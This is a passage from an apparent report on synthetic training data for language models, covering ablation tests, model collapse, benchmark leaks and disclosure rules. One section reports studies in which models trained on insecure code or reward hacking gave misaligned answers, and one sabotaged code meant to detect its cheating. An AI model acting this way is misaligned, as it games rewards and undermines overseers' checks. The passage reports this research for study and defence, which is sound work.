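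Mixing purposes can also prevent a model from over-optimising for one of them. When the Olmo 3 team ran RL only on prompts with checkable constraints, the score for general response quality fell as the instruction-following score rose. RL on a mix of domains kept both scores high. The mixed runs had lower training rewards than the single-domain runs but did at least as well on the final tests. Training reward is therefore not a reliable measure of what the data taught.

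The order of training stages also matters. For Granite 4.1, IBM found that a stage of RL for helpfulness and chat lowered mathematics scores. IBM then added a mathematics stage, and scores on one test of grade-school problems ended about 4 points higher than they were after SFT.

### Testing one set

The basic test is an ablation, which trains the model again without the set and compares the two results:

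1. Fix the starting model, the rest of the mix and the training settings.
2. Train one copy with the set and one without it.
3. Measure the target behaviour, preferably on a test that nobody used to design the data.
4. Measure the behaviours that the other sets are meant to teach.
5. Repeat both runs with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and other chance details.

If each version has n runs, and the scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the uncertainty of the difference between the two averages is

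standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

A difference smaller than about twice the standard error could easily be due to chance, and with only a few seeds the developer should require an even larger difference.

Removing a set also makes the training data smaller, which can lower scores by itself. A third version, with the set replaced by the same amount of ordinary chat, separates the two causes. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the average percentage over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

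| Measure (invented data) | Full mix | Harmlessness set removed | Set replaced by ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 (94–96) | 63 (61–66) | 64 (62–66) |
| Acceptable requests refused | 7 (6–8) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Prompts with every constraint met | 75 (74–76) | 70 (69–71) | 74 (73–75) |
| Mathematics problems solved | 61 (58–64) | 62 (60–64) | 61 (59–63) |

The harmlessness set taught the model to refuse harmful requests, since those refusals fall by 32 points without it, but it also caused most of the over-refusal. Removing the set lowers instruction following by 5 points, about six times the standard error of 0.8, so the drop is real. Adding ordinary chat data restores nearly all of it, so the harmlessness set apparently helped instruction following by supplying more examples of conversation. The 1-point change in mathematics is about half its standard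 error of 2.1 and is indistinguishable from noise.

### What removal showed for Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 team ran tests like this on its 8-billion-parameter model, whose full SFT mix has 939,344 examples:

| Training data | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
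| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 58.9 |

Safety data mostly affected safety, which the team calls "orthogonal" to the other skills. IFEval fell by 1.8 points without the safety data, but this may be noise. When Ettinger and colleagues ran the same tests repeatedly on the same models, IFEval scores had an average standard deviation of 0.9, so the difference between two single results would have a standard deviation of about 1.2. Any variation from training would add to that.

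The persona data, generated from descriptions of imagined users, covers mathematics, coding and precise instructions. Removing it lowered the model's IFEval score by 19 points, even though the persona instructions were only about 3% of the mix. This is strong evidence that the data taught the model IFEval's constraints, but weaker evidence that it taught a general skill, because the team wrote its seed prompts from IFEval's list of constraint types and the finished model did badly on new types.

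Removing one dataset at a time can make a useful set look useless if another set teaches the same thing. In the mathematics tests, persona prompts supplied about 220,000 of the roughly 334,000 examples, yet removing them raised the GSM8K score slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8. (*Tulu 3* lists GSM8K among the scores that fell, but its own results show this rise.) Removing all the mathematics data lowered the score by 12 points. A developer who dropped two overlapping sets because each looked useless when tested alone would lose the skill they both teach.

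Adding sets to a small mix has a different weakness, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to a set's purpose. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding multilingual data raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 30.2, and adding safety data instead raised it to 33.0, though neither set was meant to improve general chat in English. The starting mix had only reasoning problems, so almost any ordinary conversation would probably have helped, and each addition could also double the amount of data.

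How many seeds a developer needs depends on the model. Across five seeds, the average score of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so the falls of 1.2 to 2.1 points in the table's last column are much larger than the variation between seeds. The full-mix row uses the best of the five seeds, but this raises its score by only a few tenths of a point. For the 70-billion-parameter model, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6. At that size, a single pair of runs could have hidden any of those falls or produced one by chance.

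Running the whole test for every set takes a lot of computing. A mix of 16 sets with three seeds needs 51 runs, including those with the full mix. If each run took as much computing as Tülu 3's SFT, the total would be about 9,800 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 163,000 for the larger. Evaluation adds to this, and it took 10–20% of the computing budget while the Olmo 3 team was developing its smaller reasoning model. Developers therefore test on small models or short runs and assume the results carry over.

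### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An ablation can only find effects that someone thinks to measure. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found one that few developers would have looked for. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any output that contained more than numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

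The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

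The transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, or at least the same starting parameters. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a Qwen model, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters, could affect each other.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step, of size η, towards imitating the teacher's output, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

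Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even lists of numbers, therefore pulls the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same output then corresponds to different changes inside each. It also covers only a single small step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives real training.

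A preference for owls is harmless, and the effect was less consistent in an open Qwen model, where only some animal preferences transferred. But the condition is common, because developers often generate data with an earlier version of the model they are training, as DeepSeek did for R1. Stricter filtering won't help, because the text contains nothing for a filter to find. Developers can instead use a generator from another model family, or test the generator for unwanted traits before using its output.

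### Narrow data with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a visible flaw in the training data affects the model's behavior far more widely than expected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The data contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

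The effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on the same insecure code after the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the model seems to have learned something from the assistant's unexplained willingness to harm the user. A developer who evaluated only coding would have missed the problem, because insecure code can still pass its tests.

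Later work made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used training datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

RL can have the same result. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained a model in real coding environments where it could cheat. After learning to cheat, the model tried to sabotage research code in 12% of runs when asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating. A faulty success check can therefore change how a model behaves in unrelated tasks, as well as waste training.

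Further fine-tuning can reverse the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. It also describes an internal feature, associated with morally questionable characters, whose activity predicted whether a model would become misaligned. A developer could monitor such a feature during training as well as testing the finished model.

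### Model collapse

Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment can both follow from a single round of training, whereas model collapse is a gradual loss of quality over many rounds, as each model trains on the previous model's output. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

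When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If 1% of documents cover a topic, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model trained on a sample without the topic can't pass it on, so later models can't recover it. Each model also adds its own errors to those it learned from the previous one.

This experiment replaced all the data at every round, and developers rarely do that. Even in the same study, keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when new synthetic data joins the existing data. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, a simple model that fits a line or plane to data. If E is the test error after training on real data, then after n rounds

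error when each round replaces the data = n × E
error when each round adds to the data ≤ (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

Errors grow without limit when each round of data replaces the last. If the rounds accumulate instead, round i supplies only a 1/i share of the data, so its errors contribute about 1/i² to the total, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. In experiments with small language models, quality declined when data was replaced and held steady when it accumulated.

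More recent evidence supports keeping real data in the mix, though most of it covers only one round. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased web text, but mixes with textbook-style text showed patterns that the theory predicts. In IBM's experiments with synthetic code, which Kili Technology summarises, a small model trained on one type of synthetic code alone scored 5.6 on a Python benchmark, and adding 20% raw code raised the score to 52.9. Such a large jump probably reflects a missing format or style more than lost knowledge, since the synthetic-only model scored 40.9 on another Python benchmark.

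Developers can therefore avoid collapse as long as they keep real data and can recognise it. Recognising it is getting harder because new web pages increasingly contain unlabelled model-written text. Checks that don't rely on the generator, such as running code, should also help by correcting errors that the next model would otherwise learn, but they do not restore rare material that the generator has stopped producing.

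### Benchmark content that leaks through generators

A generator can put benchmark questions into the training data without the developer noticing. Suppose the generator was trained on a test that includes the tank problem. When asked for a new problem about rates, it might write: "Water enters a 180-litre cistern at 12 litres a minute while 3 litres a minute seep out. When is it full?" The student then trains on a test question that its developer never collected.

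Models can readily reproduce their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, with only the markers that open a user's turn and letting it continue. The researchers compared the output with the model's 939,000 SFT examples by meaning as well as wording. Much of the output closely matched training examples, and comparing wording alone would have missed most of the matches. A model trained on such output is indirectly trained on the generator's own dataset.

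Most decontamination tools check wording. The Tülu 3 team looked for shared runs of eight tokens and counted a test question as leaked if such runs covered more than half of it. This removed 11.3% of one mathematics set. The method catches a copied problem with different numbers if enough of the wording survives, but it would miss the cistern problem. The team also tried comparing questions by meaning, but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

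Paraphrased leaks can substantially inflate benchmark scores. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions, and it matched GPT-4 on those benchmarks. They also found reworded test questions in a synthetic dataset that OpenAI's models had generated.

The effect of a leak varies by test. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on the original data and an otherwise matched model on data with the benchmark matches removed. The leaks clearly inflated scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension tests. But although GSM8K had leaked completely, the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it, perhaps because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. Some of the score difference on DROP may reflect legitimate learning,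 since the cleaning also removed more than 60,000 examples from sources that included the benchmark's training questions.

A student model whose pretraining ended before a benchmark appeared can still learn the benchmark's questions from data written by a generator trained afterwards. The benchmark therefore has to be newer than every model that wrote any of the data, or its questions have to stay private. Kili Technology found no published description of decontamination in Granite 4.2's pretraining or fine-tuning.

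### How practitioners check their data

The tests above come mostly from teams that publish their methods. The interview study by Kapania and colleagues covers more ordinary practice. Its 29 participants came from 14 organisations in the United States and were not a random sample, so the results don't show how common each practice was across the industry. Practice may also have changed since 2024.

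Many people checked samples by eye. One did so every few weeks and often found that the generator had not followed its prompt. Others said that team members judged the same data differently. One person, whose project simulated user data, had no method for evaluating it and instead looked at how useful the data was downstream.

Only a few practitioners did anything like the tests described here. Two, among others, ran small studies with human experts such as doctors, and trained models on small synthetic datasets to measure the effect. Another team had the generator rate its confidence in its own output, and treated any output rated above 90% as high quality. The practitioner who described this method acknowledged that it was circular.

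Part of the difficulty was deciding what good data would look like. Practitioners wanted variety, but one measured it by calling the generator a thousand times and counting the duplicates, a check that a thousand different questions on a single topic, such as tanks, would pass. Teams also mostly chose whichever generator was available or newest, without comparing how well models learned from each one's output.

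Some practitioners used the same or similar models to write the training data, write the test questions and score the answers. If the models share a mistake, training on it would raise the score, and the mistake would look like an improvement even in a careful ablation. To catch shared errors, a developer needs at least one test whose questions and grading come from outside that family of models, such as one that people write and grade. Interviewees disagreed about model collapse, with some expecting good synthetic data mixed with real data to be safe and others expecting errors to build up over time.

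## What disclosure rules ask about purpose

A developer may know what a dataset was meant to teach, and may even have tested what it did teach, without telling anyone. What outsiders learn depends partly on what disclosure rules require developers to report. Most of these rules are better at getting developers to name the generator than to explain why they used it.

The question of purpose is older than the current use of synthetic data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing it. The datasheet, which is voluntary, begins with why the dataset was created, including whether its makers had a particular task in mind. Each datasheet covers one dataset, which suits questions of purpose because a developer usually builds a dataset with one or two aims. Later rules cover the generator or the whole system, and are somewhat less precise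 about purpose as a result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of a scorecard that rates AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two of the indicators are specifically about synthetic data, which no indicator in earlier editions was.

The first asks a company to name its five largest sources of synthetic data by volume. The second asks, for those five, "what is the primary purpose for data generation?" The criteria that Stanford CRFM prints in each company's report define a source as a "non-human mechanism", such as a machine learning model, that generates the data. A program that writes logic puzzles from a template would therefore count as a source, as would a language model.

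Each indicator comes with an example answer. For sources, the imaginary company says it used only its previous model X and an early checkpoint of its current model Y. For purpose, it says X generates instruction-tuning data, and Y generates candidate responses that people choose between to create preference data for RL.

The sample answer about the data's purpose sets a low standard. It identifies the type of training the data is for but no behaviour more specific than following instructions, even though instruction-tuning data can teach algebra, refusals or tool calls. A company that copied the answer and changed only the names would presumably earn the point.

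Other indicators are stricter. To get the point for language composition, a company must report every language that makes up at least 1% of its data, to two significant figures. For the subject matter of its data, it must be more specific than "internet data". The notes on synthetic data purpose set no minimum level of detail and only repeat the definition of a source. A separate indicator on capabilities partly makes up for this by requiring a company to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training. But a company can list "reasoning" without saying whether it used synthetic data to train for it.

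The limit of five sources can hide important data. Wan and colleagues introduced such limits after companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, and they were lenient about how companies ranked their sources. But a dataset's size is a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic's ethical-advice data, for example, was small but had a large effect. A company whose sixth-largest generator wrote such data could omit it and still get both points. The ranking can also depend on whether the company counts records or tokens.

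The word "primary" causes a similar problem. A company that used one model to write mathematics solutions, refusals and tool calls would have to give a single purpose for all three, because they came from one source.

Synthetic data that a company downloads can fall outside both indicators. For example, Alpaca is a public dataset generated by an OpenAI model. Under the index's criteria, a company that trains on Alpaca would report it with its other public datasets, and no indicator covers the purpose of those.

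Two members of the index team independently score each answer as 1 or 0. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores in the 2025 edition and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its initial scores and had a week to respond. The changes that followed raised the average total by 9.7 points, so a company can still supply information it left out at first.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a company that never explains the purpose of its synthetic data loses one point out of 100. Some companies can avoid even that by not taking part. The index team contacted 23 developers, and seven submitted reports. The team used public documents to score six of the others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, and gave no score to the remaining ten, among them Microsoft and Nvidia. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in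 2024 to 30% in 2025.

There seems to be no 2026 edition so far. Some citations give 2026 because Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal that year, but they refer to the same edition. Its scores are for the model each company considered its flagship in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of these.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, free or for payment. Developers must post documentation again before releasing any update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including one made by fine-tuning. The law defines training to include testing and validation, so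 the summary should also cover data used only for those.

The last of the summary's twelve required topics is whether the developer used, or continuously uses, synthetic data generation. The law says that developers "may" also describe why they needed the synthetic data or what they wanted it to achieve. This description is optional, so a developer can just answer "yes", although some legal summaries present the description as a duty.

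The rest of the list supports this reading. For the ninth topic, cleaning and processing, the developer must include the intended purpose of the work, so the legislature evidently knew how to require a statement of purpose when it wanted one.

The optional sentence also stayed in the bill through several rounds of drafting. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, already includes it. Legislators later relaxed some nearby requirements. For instance, the June version required sample values for each category of data, while the final law requires only a description of the types of data. The bill's author told the committee that consumers would learn whether developers were using synthetic data to fill gaps in their sources, but an answer of only "yes" does not tell consumers which gaps.

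A separate duty relates more closely to purpose. Under the second topic, the developer must explain "how the datasets further the intended purpose" of the system. This duty covers synthetic datasets too, but it concerns the system's purpose, and the law doesn't specify whether the developer has to discuss each dataset separately.

Suppose a developer trains the pump shop's assistant on 40,000 generated conversations in which customers ask for refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The developer could arguably meet the disclosure duty by writing, "Our datasets help the assistant serve customers accurately." The law doesn't clearly require the developer to state the actual purpose, as in, "We generated conversations to teach the assistant to turn down refunds that the policy forbids."

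It is also unclear whether the developer has to name the model that generated the data. The first topic is the sources or owners of the datasets, and the law doesn't specify whether that model counts as a source.

The law's definition of synthetic data generation complicates even the yes-or-no question. It defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This fits an older use of synthetic data, such as a hospital replacing patients' records with invented ones that have similar statistics. Kapania and colleagues noted in early 2025 that much policy guidance was still about privacy, and gave a Singaporean guide from 2024 as an example.

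The definition fits only some of the data used to train assistants. When GPT-3 expanded a pool of human-written tasks, the pool was plainly seed data. When a model writes refusals from a written policy, it's hard to say what the seed data is, or which of its statistical characteristics the refusals share. A developer could try answering "no" about data that any researcher would call synthetic, but that would be legally risky.

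AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a state Assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. A developer that posts no summary, or one the state considers inadequate, could face enforcement. Leaving out the optional description of the synthetic data's purpose should not carry that risk.

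### xAI's court challenge

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that revealing trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of its property.

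In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement during the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it hard to find that xAI was likely to win. He considered the disclosures probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than most other speech.

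xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026. The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replied in July that the law gives consumers facts they can use to choose between models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling this "classic commercial speech". At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a fair question about a law whose list of topics is expressly open-ended.

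Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply. The appeal is only about temporary relief for xAI, so a win would not strike down the law, but it would free xAI for now from explaining how its datasets further Grok's purpose. The law already lets xAI choose whether to describe the purpose of its synthetic data.

If xAI wins, the court's reasoning could matter more than the outcome. xAI wants to narrow the Zauderer doctrine, which makes it easier for governments to require factual disclosures from businesses. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that xAI's arguments would call into question many other AI transparency requirements, including those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

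### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Free and open-source models are not exempt. The section on synthetic data has five fields:

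1. Whether the provider, or someone acting for it, created AI-generated data to train the model.
2. The modality of that data, such as text, images or audio.
3. The names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, with links to their own summaries where available.
4. Information about any other models that generated it, including the provider's own unreleased ones.
5. Optional comments.

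None of these fields covers the purpose of the data. A provider can explain it in the comments, much as a developer in California can volunteer a description. Elsewhere in the form, the Commission asks about purpose only for the programs that providers use to crawl the web.

This is probably because the European Commission wants the summary to help people exercise their legal rights, with copyright holders as the main example. The fourth field may require providers to describe what the generating model was trained on, if they know. Otherwise a provider could train a private model on a publisher's archive, have that model write new text, and report only the new text. The Commission also mentions distillation, because companies may want to know when someone has used their models to train others. For both aims, which model wrote the data matters more than what the data was meant to teach.

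The section covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", including model feedback used in RL. It excludes using models to clean or enrich data, such as by writing image descriptions. Some methods are hard to classify. RL on mathematics problems seems to fall outside the section when a program checks the answers, because no other model is involved, but RL with a model as the judge would probably fall inside it. Rephrased web pages could count as either another model's output or enriched data.

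As in the Stanford index, a synthetic dataset that anyone can download counts as a public dataset. For the smaller public datasets, the provider gives a general description, which could mention that the content is synthetic. Again, there is no field for the data's purpose.

The form doesn't reveal how much of the data is synthetic, either. The provider gives the total amount of text after processing by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

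#### Documents retrieved during use

The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover documents that a model receives while in operation, such as those fetched for RAG, unless the model learns from them. Some data labeled "RAG" therefore has to be reported and some doesn't. For example, a developer that fine-tunes a model on generated questions about a pump manual has to report those questions as training data, but if a shop later connects the finished model to its own manuals, the mandatory sections of the summary don't cover them. The Commission notes that retrieved documents can strongly influence a model's answers, and lets providers disclose them voluntarily.

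#### Updates and enforcement

A provider has to publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. If it later trains the model on more data that the summary should reflect, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data calls for a materially significant change. California instead requires a developer to update its documentation before releasing a substantial modification. A provider that fine-tunes its model every month might therefore update its California documentation several times before it updates its EU summary.

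The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date for its AI Office to start enforcing the duty. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and request corrections, but it won't check whether the provider used particular works. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

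A provider that trained on another model's output would risk a fine if it left the whole synthetic data section blank, but it could comply by naming the models that generated the data without stating the data's purpose.

### Documentation for EU regulators

Regulators can get more detail than the public. The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use to meet this requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but the requirement applies to providers whether or not they sign.

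The form covers both the models and the methods that a provider used to generate synthetic data, whereas the public template mainly covers the models. The form has no separate field for the data's purpose, but the provider must explain its key design choices in training and the reasons for them, which could well include purpose. For instance, a provider might explain that it added generated refusals because an earlier version of its model had answered dangerous questions. Providers don't have to publish the form, so the AI Office could read a statement of purpose that the public might never see.

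### The same data under each instrument

Suppose a company wants to disclose as little as it can about the synthetic data it used to train a general-purpose model. A well-known open model wrote 400,000 mathematics solutions and 40,000 conversations about refunds, and the company's own unreleased model wrote 5,000 refusals.

For the Stanford index, the developer would name both models and give reasoning as the primary purpose of one and harmlessness as the primary purpose of the other. It could leave out the refund conversations, although they outnumber the refusals by eight to one. In California, it would say that it used synthetic data generation and add a general sentence about how its datasets serve the product. In the EU's public summary, it would tick "yes" and "text", name the open model and briefly describe its own model. No law requires datasheets, but an outsider would need one for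 each of the three sets to learn what all of the data was for.

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Source asked | Purpose asked | Level of detail | Consequence of silence about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) | Voluntary | Yes, who created the dataset | Yes, for each dataset | Written answers | None |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | Voluntary, though the team scores some companies that don't take part | Yes, the top five generators by volume | Yes, the primary purpose for each of the five | A sentence can be enough | Loss of one point out of 100 |
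| California's AB 2013 | Binding | Sources or owners of datasets; unclear whether this includes generators | Optional for synthetic data; developers must say how datasets further the system's purpose | High-level summary | None for the optional description; possible enforcement action for omitting a required topic |
| EU template, Article 53(1)(d) | Binding | Yes, the models that generated the data | No | Names of models on the market, and information about others | None; fines are possible if required fields are missing |
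| EU Code of Practice documentation form | Signing is voluntary; the underlying duty is binding, with an exemption for some open models | Yes, models and methods | No separate field, but providers explain key design choices | More technical, and for regulators on request | None specific to synthetic data; fines are possible if required documentation is missing |

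## What developers have said about purpose

Developers' answers to these questions range from long passages of technical detail to "Not disclosed". The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows the fairest comparison, because every company was asked the same question. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports on all 13 companies. One of them, Midjourney, makes an image generator. Of the other 12, whose models mainly work with text, seven earned the point for disclosing the purpose of their synthetic data.

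### IBM, AI21, Writer and Anthropic

IBM's explanation of the purpose of Granite 3.3's synthetic data is one of the clearer ones. In the report that Stanford CRFM published, IBM names five models that generated the data: two Mixtral models from Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and two Granite models specialised in code. IBM says it used all five to create SFT and RL data that "targets specific behaviors including reasoning, instruction following, harmlessness" and key uses such as RAG and tool use.

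IBM disclosed which behaviours it wanted and which stages of training used the data, but not which generator served which purpose, how much data each purpose received, or how it checked the data. Readers can guess some of the generators' purposes from their names. IBM researchers had already published a method of generating RAG conversations with Mixtral 8x7B, so the same model may have written RAG data for Granite 3.3. The two code models presumably wrote code, but coding isn't on IBM's list of purposes. The list is worded with "including", so it may omit coding and other purposes.

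IBM also reported that it acquired no new human-generated data for the model. It therefore probably relied heavily on synthetic data, along with public and licensed datasets, to teach these behaviours.

Unlike IBM, the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave a purpose for each model it used to generate data. It said that Jamba 1.5 generates instruction-tuning data and that a checkpoint of Jamba 1.6 generates candidate responses for people to choose between. But this answer, printed in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, is the index's sample answer with the names of AI21's models inserted. AI21's answer about sources follows the sample in the same way.

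The answer may still be true, since the sample describes a common arrangement, but it is weak evidence because a company could write it without looking at its own records. AI21 reveals more in its answer about human annotators, who rated the model's responses for faults such as bias, toxicity, misinformation and outdated claims, and rewrote the poor ones for use in later training. Readers can infer which faults AI21 wanted to reduce from this answer, but not from the one about synthetic data.

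Writer, which sells AI to businesses, used an internal model to write domain-specific data for fine-tuning Palmyra X5 for "enterprise applications", according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Writer doesn't name the domains in its description of the data, but its instructions to annotators, given elsewhere in the report, cover finance, healthcare and law. Even with the domains known, it is unclear what behaviour the data was meant to teach. Financial data, for example, could teach a model to calculate a ratio, follow a reporting format or decline to recommend a share.

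Writer, the developer of Palmyra X5, says it trained the model on public internet data, licensed data and synthetic data. It says it used filtered web crawls to give the model a general understanding of language. A press report described the model as trained entirely on synthetic data, which, taken literally, contradicts Writer's account. Writer reports using 4 trillion tokens of text for pretraining and 80 billion for fine-tuning. If all the synthetic text was for fine-tuning, as its stated purpose suggests, it made up at most 2% of the total, excluding 20 million preference pairs.

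The two accounts would be compatible if the press report was about fine-tuning, though "entirely" would probably still be too strong, because Writer's annotators also labelled and rewrote some data. They would also be compatible if Writer had a model rewrite the web pages before pretraining, since rewritten pages count as synthetic. Writer doesn't mention doing this or report what share of the data at either stage was synthetic. Its itemised answers are better evidence than a press summary, but Writer gives no outside party access to the data needed to check them.

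Anthropic's entry for Claude 4 gives neither a generator nor a purpose for synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* describes the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The index team prepared this report, but its notes attribute the explanation to Anthropic. The team gave no points for either indicator.

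The report quotes one clue from the Claude 4 system card, a document Anthropic publishes about a model's training, abilities and risks. The card lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among the training data. The index team took this to include synthetic data, but the phrase would fit almost any purpose.

### The other companies in the index

This table gives the answers of the eight other companies that make language models, with their scores for naming the sources of synthetic data and for explaining its purpose:

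| Company and model | Who prepared the report | Purpose given | Sources | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | Finding and correcting harmful behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | Making the models more robust to attacks | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | Mathematical content, code and reasoning responses, each with a named generator | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | Preventing an unstable start to RL | 1 | 1 |
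| OpenAI, o3 | Company | "Not disclosed" | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | "Not disclosed" | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | No information | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | No information | 0 | 0 |

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it uses models to write adversarial prompts and find harmful behaviour in Gemini. It then revises the responses with a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, and people also revise some of them. Google also uses similar data to train reward models and in reinforcement learning.

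All of this is about harmlessness. Google also mentions generating synthetic voices and text conversations but doesn't explain what they were for. Elsewhere it says that its post-training data included tool-use data, but it doesn't say whether a model generated any of it. A reader who took the answer as complete would conclude that Google generates data only for safety, which is hard to believe of a leading developer.

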